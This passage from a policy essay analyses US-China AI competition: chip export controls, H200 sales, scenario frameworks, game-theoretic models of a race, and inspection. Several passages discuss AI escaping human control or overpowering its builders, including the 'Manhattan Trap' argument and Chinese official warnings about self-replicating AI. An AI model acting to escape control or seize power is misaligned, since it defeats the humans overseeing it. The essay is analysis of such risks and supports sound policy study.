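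Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to affect Chinese laboratories first, because they use copied data to update existing models. The loss of rented compute should matter more for the next large training runs. The measures came too close together for anyone to separate their effects cleanly, but the timing of model releases in 2027 offers a rough indication. If small updates slow down early in the year, copying probably mattered a good deal. If they continue as before and only the flagship models arrive late, chips were the more serious constraint.

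### If China catches up anyway

Many people think the restrictions can only delay China, and their argument is strong. China has stayed an average of seven months behind through several rounds of controls. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. Any given ability takes less computing power to achieve each year, so even a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips will eventually reach today's frontier. China's supply is also growing. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years to a fifth in 2025, and the company plans to release its Ascend 960DT training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The bank UBS thinks domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

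The 90 percent share of the Chinese market that UBS forecasts could still be a small share of the world's compute, especially if the controls keep foreign chips out. Huawei could sell every chip it makes and still fall further behind Nvidia. The past few years don't prove that controls are useless, either, because China was renting and smuggling American chips, and the gap might have been wider without them.

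The argument is much stronger as a claim about when China will reach a given level of ability than as a claim that it will catch up with the United States. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the controls could permanently stop China from reaching today's American abilities. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. But to match the newest American models, China would need either enough chips of its own or a slowdown in American progress. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strictly enforcing the controls and extending them to key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s. It also concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI progress is slower and an intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s.

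A delay can be valuable even if China catches up. In August, Fist and colleagues thought the United States had about four months to prepare for Chinese models with Mythos's hacking abilities. Another 2.8 months would have given hospitals, banks and software companies 70 percent more time to repair their systems. They would also get extra time before each later generation of models, for as long as the controls held. The extra time would be worth very little, though, if they didn't use it to make repairs.

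Three months would matter less to someone who wants a lead long enough to slow down AI development safely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

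## The case for racing while selling American chips

Well-enforced chip rules might add two to five months to the American lead. Some people who want the United States to win the race think that is too little to justify the rules' downsides, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the Trump administration in January 2025 as its AI adviser. Sacks called himself "a China hawk" that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

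Unlike Aschenbrenner, Sacks measures winning by global market share, as he explains in a video on Dailymotion. He says the United States will have won if American technology has about 80 percent of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models have it. A few months' lead in the best model hardly affects American market share, but a ban on sales reduces it immediately.

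### From a chip sale to a world standard

The argument begins with CUDA, the software tools developers use to program Nvidia's chips. A laboratory that trains its models on these chips writes its code around CUDA, hires engineers who know it, and tunes each model to the chips' memory and connections. It would have to redo and retest much of this work to switch to Huawei's chips. Huang told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that half the world's AI developers were in China and that the United States "should not give that up".

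Some officials also hoped that dependence would give Washington leverage. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, a speaker recalled that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to get the Chinese "addicted" to American technology. The host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a related argument that China's reliance on chips from TSMC might lower the risk of a conflict over Taiwan.

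Sales also bring in money that Nvidia can spend on designing its next chips. In August 2025, Huang estimated that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia and expected it to grow by 50 percent annually, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I* (2025). A ban sends some of that money to Huawei, along with customers whose complaints help its engineers improve. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Sacks said he didn't want to give Huawei the whole market when Nvidia could win a large share of it with a less capable chip, Wccftech reported. But he thought the United States should keep Nvidia's best chips from China, according to Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

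The last step in the argument is that Chinese open models could spread Chinese chips to the rest of the world. If a Chinese laboratory designs an open-weight model around Huawei's chips, a bank in India might download the model, find that it runs fastest on those chips, and buy them. The bank's engineers would then learn Huawei's tools, and the next developer would design for the chips already in place. Huang fears that the world's open models will run best on foreign chips, leaving only closed models on American ones. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by May, Huawei's newest chip was already running DeepSeek's V4 model.

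Patel doubted that the dependence was as strong as Huang claimed. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and years of selling iPhones and Teslas in China didn't stop Chinese companies from building successful rivals. Huang replied that a driver can change car brands in a day, while changing computing platforms takes so much time and money that most people don't bother. DeepSeek's long effort to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips suggests that he is right about how hard it is to switch. But it also shows that a lab will do the work if it has a strong enough reason, and the Chinese government can give it one.

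Patel also noticed a tension between two of Huang's claims, that Chinese laboratories already have all the compute they need and that they would choose Nvidia because its chips are better. If the chips are better, selling them makes those laboratories stronger. Huang answered that the benefits to American technology outweigh this, but he never estimated how much stronger the laboratories would become.

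### An export plan written for allies

The Trump administration made the argument about standards official policy in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July. The administration promised to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It reasoned that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals. Groups of companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. In an executive order issued the same day as the plan, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump set the goal of getting American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide".

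The same plan called for denying advanced compute to "foreign adversaries", checking where chips are located, and extending export controls to components of chipmaking machines. So it supports selling chips to India and Brazil but gives little support for selling them to China. Huang applies the plan's reasoning about allies to China, the main rival. This requires a further argument, because an Indian bank that buys Nvidia's chips is not training the models that Washington fears.

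Some opponents of chip sales to China agree that adoption matters. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025) that the competition would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally". He still criticised the decision to let China buy the H200.

### How the H200 sales went

That decision, in December 2025, was the best test so far of the case for selling. According to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*, Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. Within days, Sacks doubted that the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in an interview quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025). He thought Beijing had figured out that Washington wanted to take market share from Huawei,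 a goal he had been explaining on television since July.

Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 and considered requiring its buyers to also buy Chinese chips in a set ratio. In January 2026, Jordamøn writes, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip. Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia's chips only overseas, while the American licences required the chips to stay in China, so a company could hardly satisfy both governments. In April, Lutnick said that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China.

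American officials had meanwhile been approving export licences. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the normally confidential figures on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), Nvidia could send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba and Tencent, and AMD had similar permission for a Tencent subsidiary. The Pentagon lists both Alibaba and Tencent as companies with alleged military backing (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chris McGuire, the former official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review (*U.S. approved exports of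 nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Korea JoongAng Daily).

Approved chips are not always delivered, and the committee's documents mark several large orders as "not shipped". In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

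Market share moved in the wrong direction for Sacks. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reported that the research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Beijing blocked most H200 sales, so the episode never tested whether large sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA. It did show that Washington can't make Chinese buyers dependent on American chips if their government won't allow it.

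Huang can reply that the offer came three years too late. Washington barred the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, and such reversals give Chinese planners a reason to avoid American chips. Kyle Chan told The Korea Times that the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, which has since grown more confident about making its own chips. Huang's reply may well be right about the past, but it is a poor argument for selling now, because Beijing has even less reason to trust an American offer in 2027 than it had in 2025.

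### Whether American chips replace Chinese ones

Noah Smith, an economics writer, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, object that Chinese firms buy both American and Chinese chips, so American sales add to China's supply without slowing its chip industry. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200 similarly expected Beijing to keep investing in Huawei whatever chips the US sold.

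Whether they are right depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 5 million chips in a year and Chinese factories can make 1 million. If Nvidia sells another 2 million, the factories will still sell all of theirs, so Nvidia's sales triple China's supply and hardly hurt Huawei. If the factories can make 6 million instead, each chip Nvidia sells takes a sale from a Chinese chipmaker and adds little to the country's total compute.

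China is currently much closer to the first case. Jordamøn reports that large orders pushed up the price of Huawei's Ascend chips by about 20 percent in a few weeks of spring 2026. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China by the end of October, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Huawei doesn't lack customers when its prices are rising, so Smith and Alperovitch have the better argument for now. Huang's argument will get stronger as Chinese factories expand, but by the time American sales could take much business from Huawei, Chinese laboratories would also need Nvidia less.

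Beijing has found a way to get some of the benefit of American chips without depending on them. CNA cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. This would be close to the worst division of the market for Washington, because American chips would be used for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, while Huawei would keep the customers it can already serve.

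The effect also depends on how many chips are sold. If the chips sold under licence come on top of the compute that IFP expects China to have in 2026, and each counts as one H100, then 200,000 of them would add 4 percent to that total. At 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio, that would shorten the American lead by about 0.2 months. All 879,868 would shorten it by 0.8 months, and the 3.4 million that companies asked for would shorten it by 2.6 months. These figures are rough, because IFP's total may already include some legal imports. They suggest that a small, capped sale would do little harm, but that selling everything companies asked for could cancel most of the benefit of closing the smuggling and rental routes.

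### What the money is worth

The revenue argument has weakened. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its profit that quarter was $65.3 billion. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter without assuming any data-centre sales to China.

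The full Chinese market would be worth much more than that. If Huang's $50 billion figure grew by half, it would reach $75 billion in 2026, or about 16 percent of Nvidia's current annual sales. Nvidia already gets some of this money. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful graphics cards, which they can buy legally, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

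More money would speed up American chip design only if Nvidia had good projects it couldn't afford. Patel asked Huang why Nvidia didn't develop several quite different kinds of chip at once. "Oh, we could," Huang said. "It's just that we don't have a better idea." The revenue argument now adds almost nothing to the case for selling to China, though it might matter again if American spending on AI collapsed, or for a smaller chipmaker.

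### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese AI is also winning customers inside the United States. In November 2026 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They considered the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted Washington to bar the models from federal contract work and to support American open models.

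These companies don't need Chinese chips to use Chinese models. An American firm can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia's hardware in Virginia, so China can win in models while the United States wins in chips. This partly supports Huang, who warned that open models spread easily and that much of the best work on them comes from China. But although selling more chips to Chinese laboratories might keep their models compatible with American hardware, it would also help the laboratories improve those models, making it harder for American models to compete.

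The more direct remedy is to release good American open models. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that such models could become global standards and have "geostrategic value", a view that has since brought Huang political protection. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*, Nvidia's board reinstated him later in November after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance intervened, partly because the two saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

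### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Much of the disagreement about chips is really about what kind of future to expect. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, tried to separate these expectations in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs. They ask three questions:

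- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, with AI strong at some tasks and weak at others?
- Will it be easy to copy breakthroughs, or hard?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate American work later?

With two answers to each question, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | China racing? | What follows for exports |
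|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten controls as far as Washington can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard weights, compute and talent; give allies secure access |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Chip controls buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Spread American systems before China fills the gap |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls that slow China, but don't hinder sales elsewhere |
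| 6 | No | Hard | No | Offer partners access and keep the critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Controls bring less benefit and may backfire; spread American systems widely |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

In World One, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and China can't quickly catch up by copying. Every advanced chip sold to a Chinese laboratory helps the one rival that might reach superintelligence first, and market share in 2031 is a minor concern by comparison. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, protect weights and data centres against theft and sabotage, and consider a new Manhattan Project. They would also seek an agreement with Beijing to limit development while safety work catches up, though they expect it to be fragile.

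In World Three, superintelligence is still possible and China is still racing, but copying is easy. The best export policy depends on why copying is easy. If China has good chips of its own, American chip controls are "essentially useless". If Chinese laboratories keep up through distillation, theft or the spread of ideas, the controls are weaker than in World One but still slow China down. The evidence from 2026 fits the second case better, because distillation may account for about half of China's progress in catching up, while Chinese factories' output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Washington would use the time gained to protect computer networks and prepare for biological attacks, since it could not count on keeping the technology to itself.

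World Seven is the closest to the world that Huang and Sacks describe. In it, superintelligence doesn't arrive, copying is easy, and China races. An American company releases a better model, and within months a Chinese company offers something similar for less. No country can keep a technical advantage for long, so the country that first gets useful systems into foreign hospitals, banks and ministries wins. Sullivan and Feldman would help American companies finance data centres abroad and would release or widely license safe versions of important models. They think export controls would do less good in this world and might in extreme cases undermine this effort.

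But they don't recommend selling advanced chips to China in any of the eight worlds. The exports they want in World Seven would go to other countries, to keep those countries from depending on Chinese systems. Someone who believes in World Seven could conclude that selling to China does little harm, but would still need Huang's argument about dependence to show that it does any good, and Beijing's import restrictions have weakened that argument.

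Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, then protect themselves against the worst ones. They favour policies that work in several worlds and that a government can reverse. Chip sales are hard to reverse, because Washington can stop issuing licences but can't recall the chips it has already let China buy. A ban is not fully reversible either, since a laboratory that has rewritten its software for Huawei chips may never return to American ones. Export policy also affects which world arrives. Selling China more compute makes it easier for China to catch up, which shifts the likely outcome from World One towards World Three.

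### The stall that did not happen

In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* used Sullivan and Feldman's first question to defend the H200 decision, which Sullivan had called "nuts". The commentary argued that strict controls made sense when officials thought more data and compute would soon produce superintelligence, because delaying China by a few years might then have given the United States a permanent advantage. But scaling now seemed "to have hit a wall", with only modest gains, and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Strict controls would therefore give up the world's largest chip market for very little.

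AI progress in 2026 has made this premise out of date. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system designed with unusual attention to security, for 27 years. The leading models are also no longer hard to tell apart, if they ever were. In late November, the best American model was well ahead of the best Chinese one on Artificial Analysis' index.

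The commentary also cited the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5 as proof that Chinese laboratories could build strong models entirely on Chinese chips. Zhipu may have done so, but other laboratories apparently haven't. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If this is right, Chinese laboratories have stayed dependent on Nvidia through years of controls, as Huang wants. They keep using Nvidia's chips because those chips are better, so legal sales aren't necessary to preserve that dependence.

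Brookings is still right that if superintelligence were far away, a lead of a few months would be worth less, and the lost market and the growth of Chinese chipmakers would matter more. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) therefore puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of the dispute over controls. One year of strong progress makes a policy that depends on a long plateau much riskier than it looked in February, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

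### A narrower case for selling

The strongest remaining argument is about countries other than China. If the United States makes its chips slow or difficult to get, buyers in Jakarta or São Paulo have a reason to consider Huawei, even if its chips are worse. The November rule leaves most countries free to buy for their own customers, but it requires licences for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, which may give buyers there that reason. Those countries are growing markets for AI as well as smuggling routes. Approving honest buyers there quickly would probably do more for American market share than trying again to sell H200s to China.

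There is also a modest case for selling China chips that are useful for running models but poor for training them. Chinese chips are already competitive for running models, so American sales of such chips are more likely to replace Chinese ones. The state-run Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reported that Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips for this work. But these chips could also run copies of a model that look for security flaws or do AI research, so even these sales would need a limit.

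Huang accepts limits in principle. He told Patel that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China at all times, and that the United States should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first ones. His opponents could agree with all that and still object to the 3.4 million chips that American companies tried to sell to China in six months.

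## Whether the race would happen whatever the US does

People who want to sell chips to China and people who want to withhold them often agree that the United States shouldn't slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears in conversations about AI safety that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't because China won't. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks has put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

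The claim that China won't slow down can mean three things: that China is already racing towards superintelligence, that it isn't racing yet but would start if superintelligence seemed close, or that rivalry between great powers forces a race whatever either government wants, because neither can trust the other to hold back. Evidence about China can help to settle the first two. The third is about incentives, and could be true even if both governments were terrified of the technology.

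### Two games

Suppose each country can either race or hold back. A country scores 10 points if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, 6 if both countries hold back, and 0 if its rival wins. A disaster, such as a war or an AI that escapes control, also scores 0, assuming a government fears destruction and subjugation equally. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

With a 10 percent risk of disaster, a country that races alone can expect 90 percent of 10 points, or 9. If both race, each can expect 4.5. The American score comes first in each cell.

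| Disaster risk 10% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 9 rather than 6 if China holds back and 4.5 rather than 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4.5, although each would have got 6 if neither had raced. This prisoner's dilemma is the best argument that a race is inevitable.

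Now raise the risk of disaster to 50 percent.

| Disaster risk 50% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The United States should still race if China races, but it now prefers to hold back if China does, because joint restraint is worth 6 to it and racing alone is worth 5. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Joint restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

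The game changes at the point where racing alone is worth the same as joint restraint. If *W*, *S* and *D* are the values of winning, joint restraint and disaster, this happens when the risk equals

(*W* − *S*) ÷ (*W* − *D*)

which is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 percent, in this example. A government that thinks disaster is much worse than defeat will reach that point sooner. If disaster scores −40, the threshold falls to 8 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*. Two people could accept his estimate and still disagree about which game the countries are playing.

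The relevant risk is the one a country runs when it races *alone*. Some of the danger of a race comes from haste, and a country without a rival has less need to hurry. Suppose the risk is 80 percent if both race but only 10 percent if one does. A lone racer still gets 9 points, so each country prefers to race, and both end up racing for 1 point each. A two-sided race could therefore be very dangerous and still not be avoidable.

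### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is a trust dilemma. Writing a month after the USCC proposed its Manhattan-style programme, they accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires both a way to defeat nuclear deterrents and a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The second is that governments know about this advantage, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes both assumptions should expect a race to defeat its own purpose.

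The first obstacle is war, because if China believed an American project would neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to stop the project early, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but then China wouldn't be racing. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and keeping China level, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

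If the United States got past that obstacle, it might still lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that the sudden leap required for a decisive advantage would leave very little time to develop ways to control the AI. An AI able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so the country could still lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

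These dangers would threaten even a country that raced alone, although haste would make some of them worse. That makes the argument stronger than a general warning about arms races. But a trust dilemma can still end in a race, and how easily depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with 10 points for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their argument.) If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one in nine, about 11 percent.

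With the payoffs in the 50 percent table above, the same calculation shows that Washington and Beijing would each need to be 71 percent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could cooperate with far from perfect verification, but this depends on joint restraint being worth several times as much as racing alone. They haven't shown that it is, because they don't put a probability on any of the three dangers.

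In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build its own because that is the smaller risk. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China cheating to below 10 percent.

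The argument also depends on both governments seeing the danger. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also leads officials to underestimate the risk of losing control. If Washington puts the risk of disaster at 50 percent and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever Washington does, so Washington's best response is to race too. Qi (2025) similarly argues in *Beyond Dualism*, a Chinese study of AI relations between countries, that countries differ in their willingness to cooperate because they perceive the risks differently.

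Only part of the trap applies to people who expect superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage. China would be less likely to start a war over such an advantage, and slower progress would allow more time for safety work. But these people also have less reason to race, because the US could survive coming second. Katzke and Futerman's most useful point is that anyone who assumes a decisive advantage when explaining why America must win has to make the same assumption when estimating how China would react.

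### Cheating and inspection

The usual reply is that China would cheat. Arms-control inspections have to prove that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets. According to research that Katzke and Futerman cite, this is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones and is separate from the rest of the economy. They concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would meet both because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence.

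This was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The American companies closest to superintelligence are pursuing it by improving the general-purpose models they sell to millions of customers, not through a separate project. In satellite images, a data centre where a million copies of a model do AI research may look exactly like one where they answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, which would bring them much closer to the commercial and military secrets that both countries want to protect.

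Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run algorithms will improve enough for developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Sullivan and Feldman expect a restraint agreement to be fragile in a race for superintelligence, partly because each side could gain so much by breaking it.

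Imperfect inspection can be enough to deter cheating, even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table with a 10 percent risk, a country that secretly races after both have agreed to hold back expects 9 points if nobody notices, and 4.5 if the other side finds out in time to race on equal terms. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 9 − 4.5*q*. This is less than the 6 points each country gets when both hold back if *q* is greater than two-thirds, so inspectors need to catch just over two cheats out of three.

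Cheating is difficult to detect in time because, if AI is speeding up its own development, a country that cheats for three months might gain an advantage worth a year of ordinary progress. An agreement made before AI reaches that stage needs less capable inspectors than one made afterwards, which favours trying early. It also means that the prisoner's dilemma makes a race likely only where inspection is poor.

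Companies face a dilemma similar to the governments'. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that AI would soon match his own specialised programming work. He carries on because other companies would build the same models without him. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in a post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). The Standard's editorial also calls competition between Anthropic and OpenAI a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can make every company in its country slow down, just as governments already make companies limit pollution. No authority can make both the United States and China slow down, so only the rivalry between the two states needs a treaty.

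A two-player model of the race also leaves out other actors. Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, warn that treating American and Chinese AI as a new Cold War oversimplifies the world in this way. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would eventually have to cover any other country that could build superintelligence. For now, the US and China have most of the compute, so a two-player model is reasonable for the next few years.

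### Whether China is already racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, some of which may be exaggerating the threat. They also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the race for nuclear weapons.

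The Chinese threat could be real even if American companies profit from it. Chinese companies' lack of secrecy is better evidence against it. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of some of their best models, and the Chinese government would probably stop them if it thought these models were leading directly to a decisive weapon. But publishing is a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and Beijing could forbid it once Chinese models took the lead.

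Paul Triolo takes a similar view in The Cairo Review. He calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy, and wrote in 2025 that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military. The Pentagon disputes this for Alibaba and Tencent, and Anthropic has reported that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. But an army can download a free model without its developer's help, so military use alone doesn't show that the companies are part of a state project.

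Beijing's main AI programme also suggests that China isn't racing to superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" policy, which promotes the use of AI throughout society. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) describes a flywheel in which innovation leads to applications, which encourage more innovation. So adoption is the priority, but Chinese planners don't see it as an alternative to better models. Revenue and experience from ordinary customers could also support work on frontier models.

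Beijing kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which may be the clearest evidence of its priorities. The chips equal roughly 13 percent of all the compute that IFP expected China to have in 2026. A government determined to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would have let them in. Beijing instead put its own chip industry first, which makes sense if it is preparing for a long competition but not if it expects the next two years to decide the outcome.

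The evidence on the other side comes mostly from industry. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among established companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence, though the news report they cite says that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. Since then, Chinese laboratories have begun talking openly about recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

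The same author's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, and that they expect AI to match people at most work but are not planning for anything far more capable. Even taking AGI seriously is a change. Thompson recalls that several experts long insisted that China's government and laboratories were not focused on it. By January 2026 the Communist Party's main newspaper was treating superintelligence as a serious subject. In *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, People's Daily (2026) discussed it with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

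State funding is harder to interpret. The chips that Beijing is subsidising could train a superintelligence, but they could also run factories, phones and surveillance systems, and China would want its own supply for those in any case. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A crash programme would have to make up much of that difference with public money and would probably have to concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories, but several Chinese companies are still competing for those chips.

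The evidence suggests that China's companies are racing to build the best models they can, while its government is pursuing AI adoption, independence in chips and political control. There is a good case for calling this a race for AI, but much less evidence that Beijing is already trying to reach superintelligence before the United States to gain a decisive advantage. A secret programme is possible, but it would need a great many chips, which Chinese companies are known to be short of.

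Even if China is racing, a US slowdown would not guarantee a Chinese win. Chinese laboratories rely partly on distilling American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. They could still catch up, but to overtake American laboratories they would have to advance without a stronger model to learn from.

### What Beijing says about losing control

Whether the two countries are in a trust dilemma depends partly on whether China's leaders fear an AI disaster. Their public statements about the danger have become more explicit. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator said that future AI might replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports.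 In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further on 16 November 2026. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay it published under the name Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people had not expected and could even threaten human survival, and that no country can deal with such risks alone. Qiushi repeated the warning in a shorter version on its website eleven days later.

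Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs, who quotes him, cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

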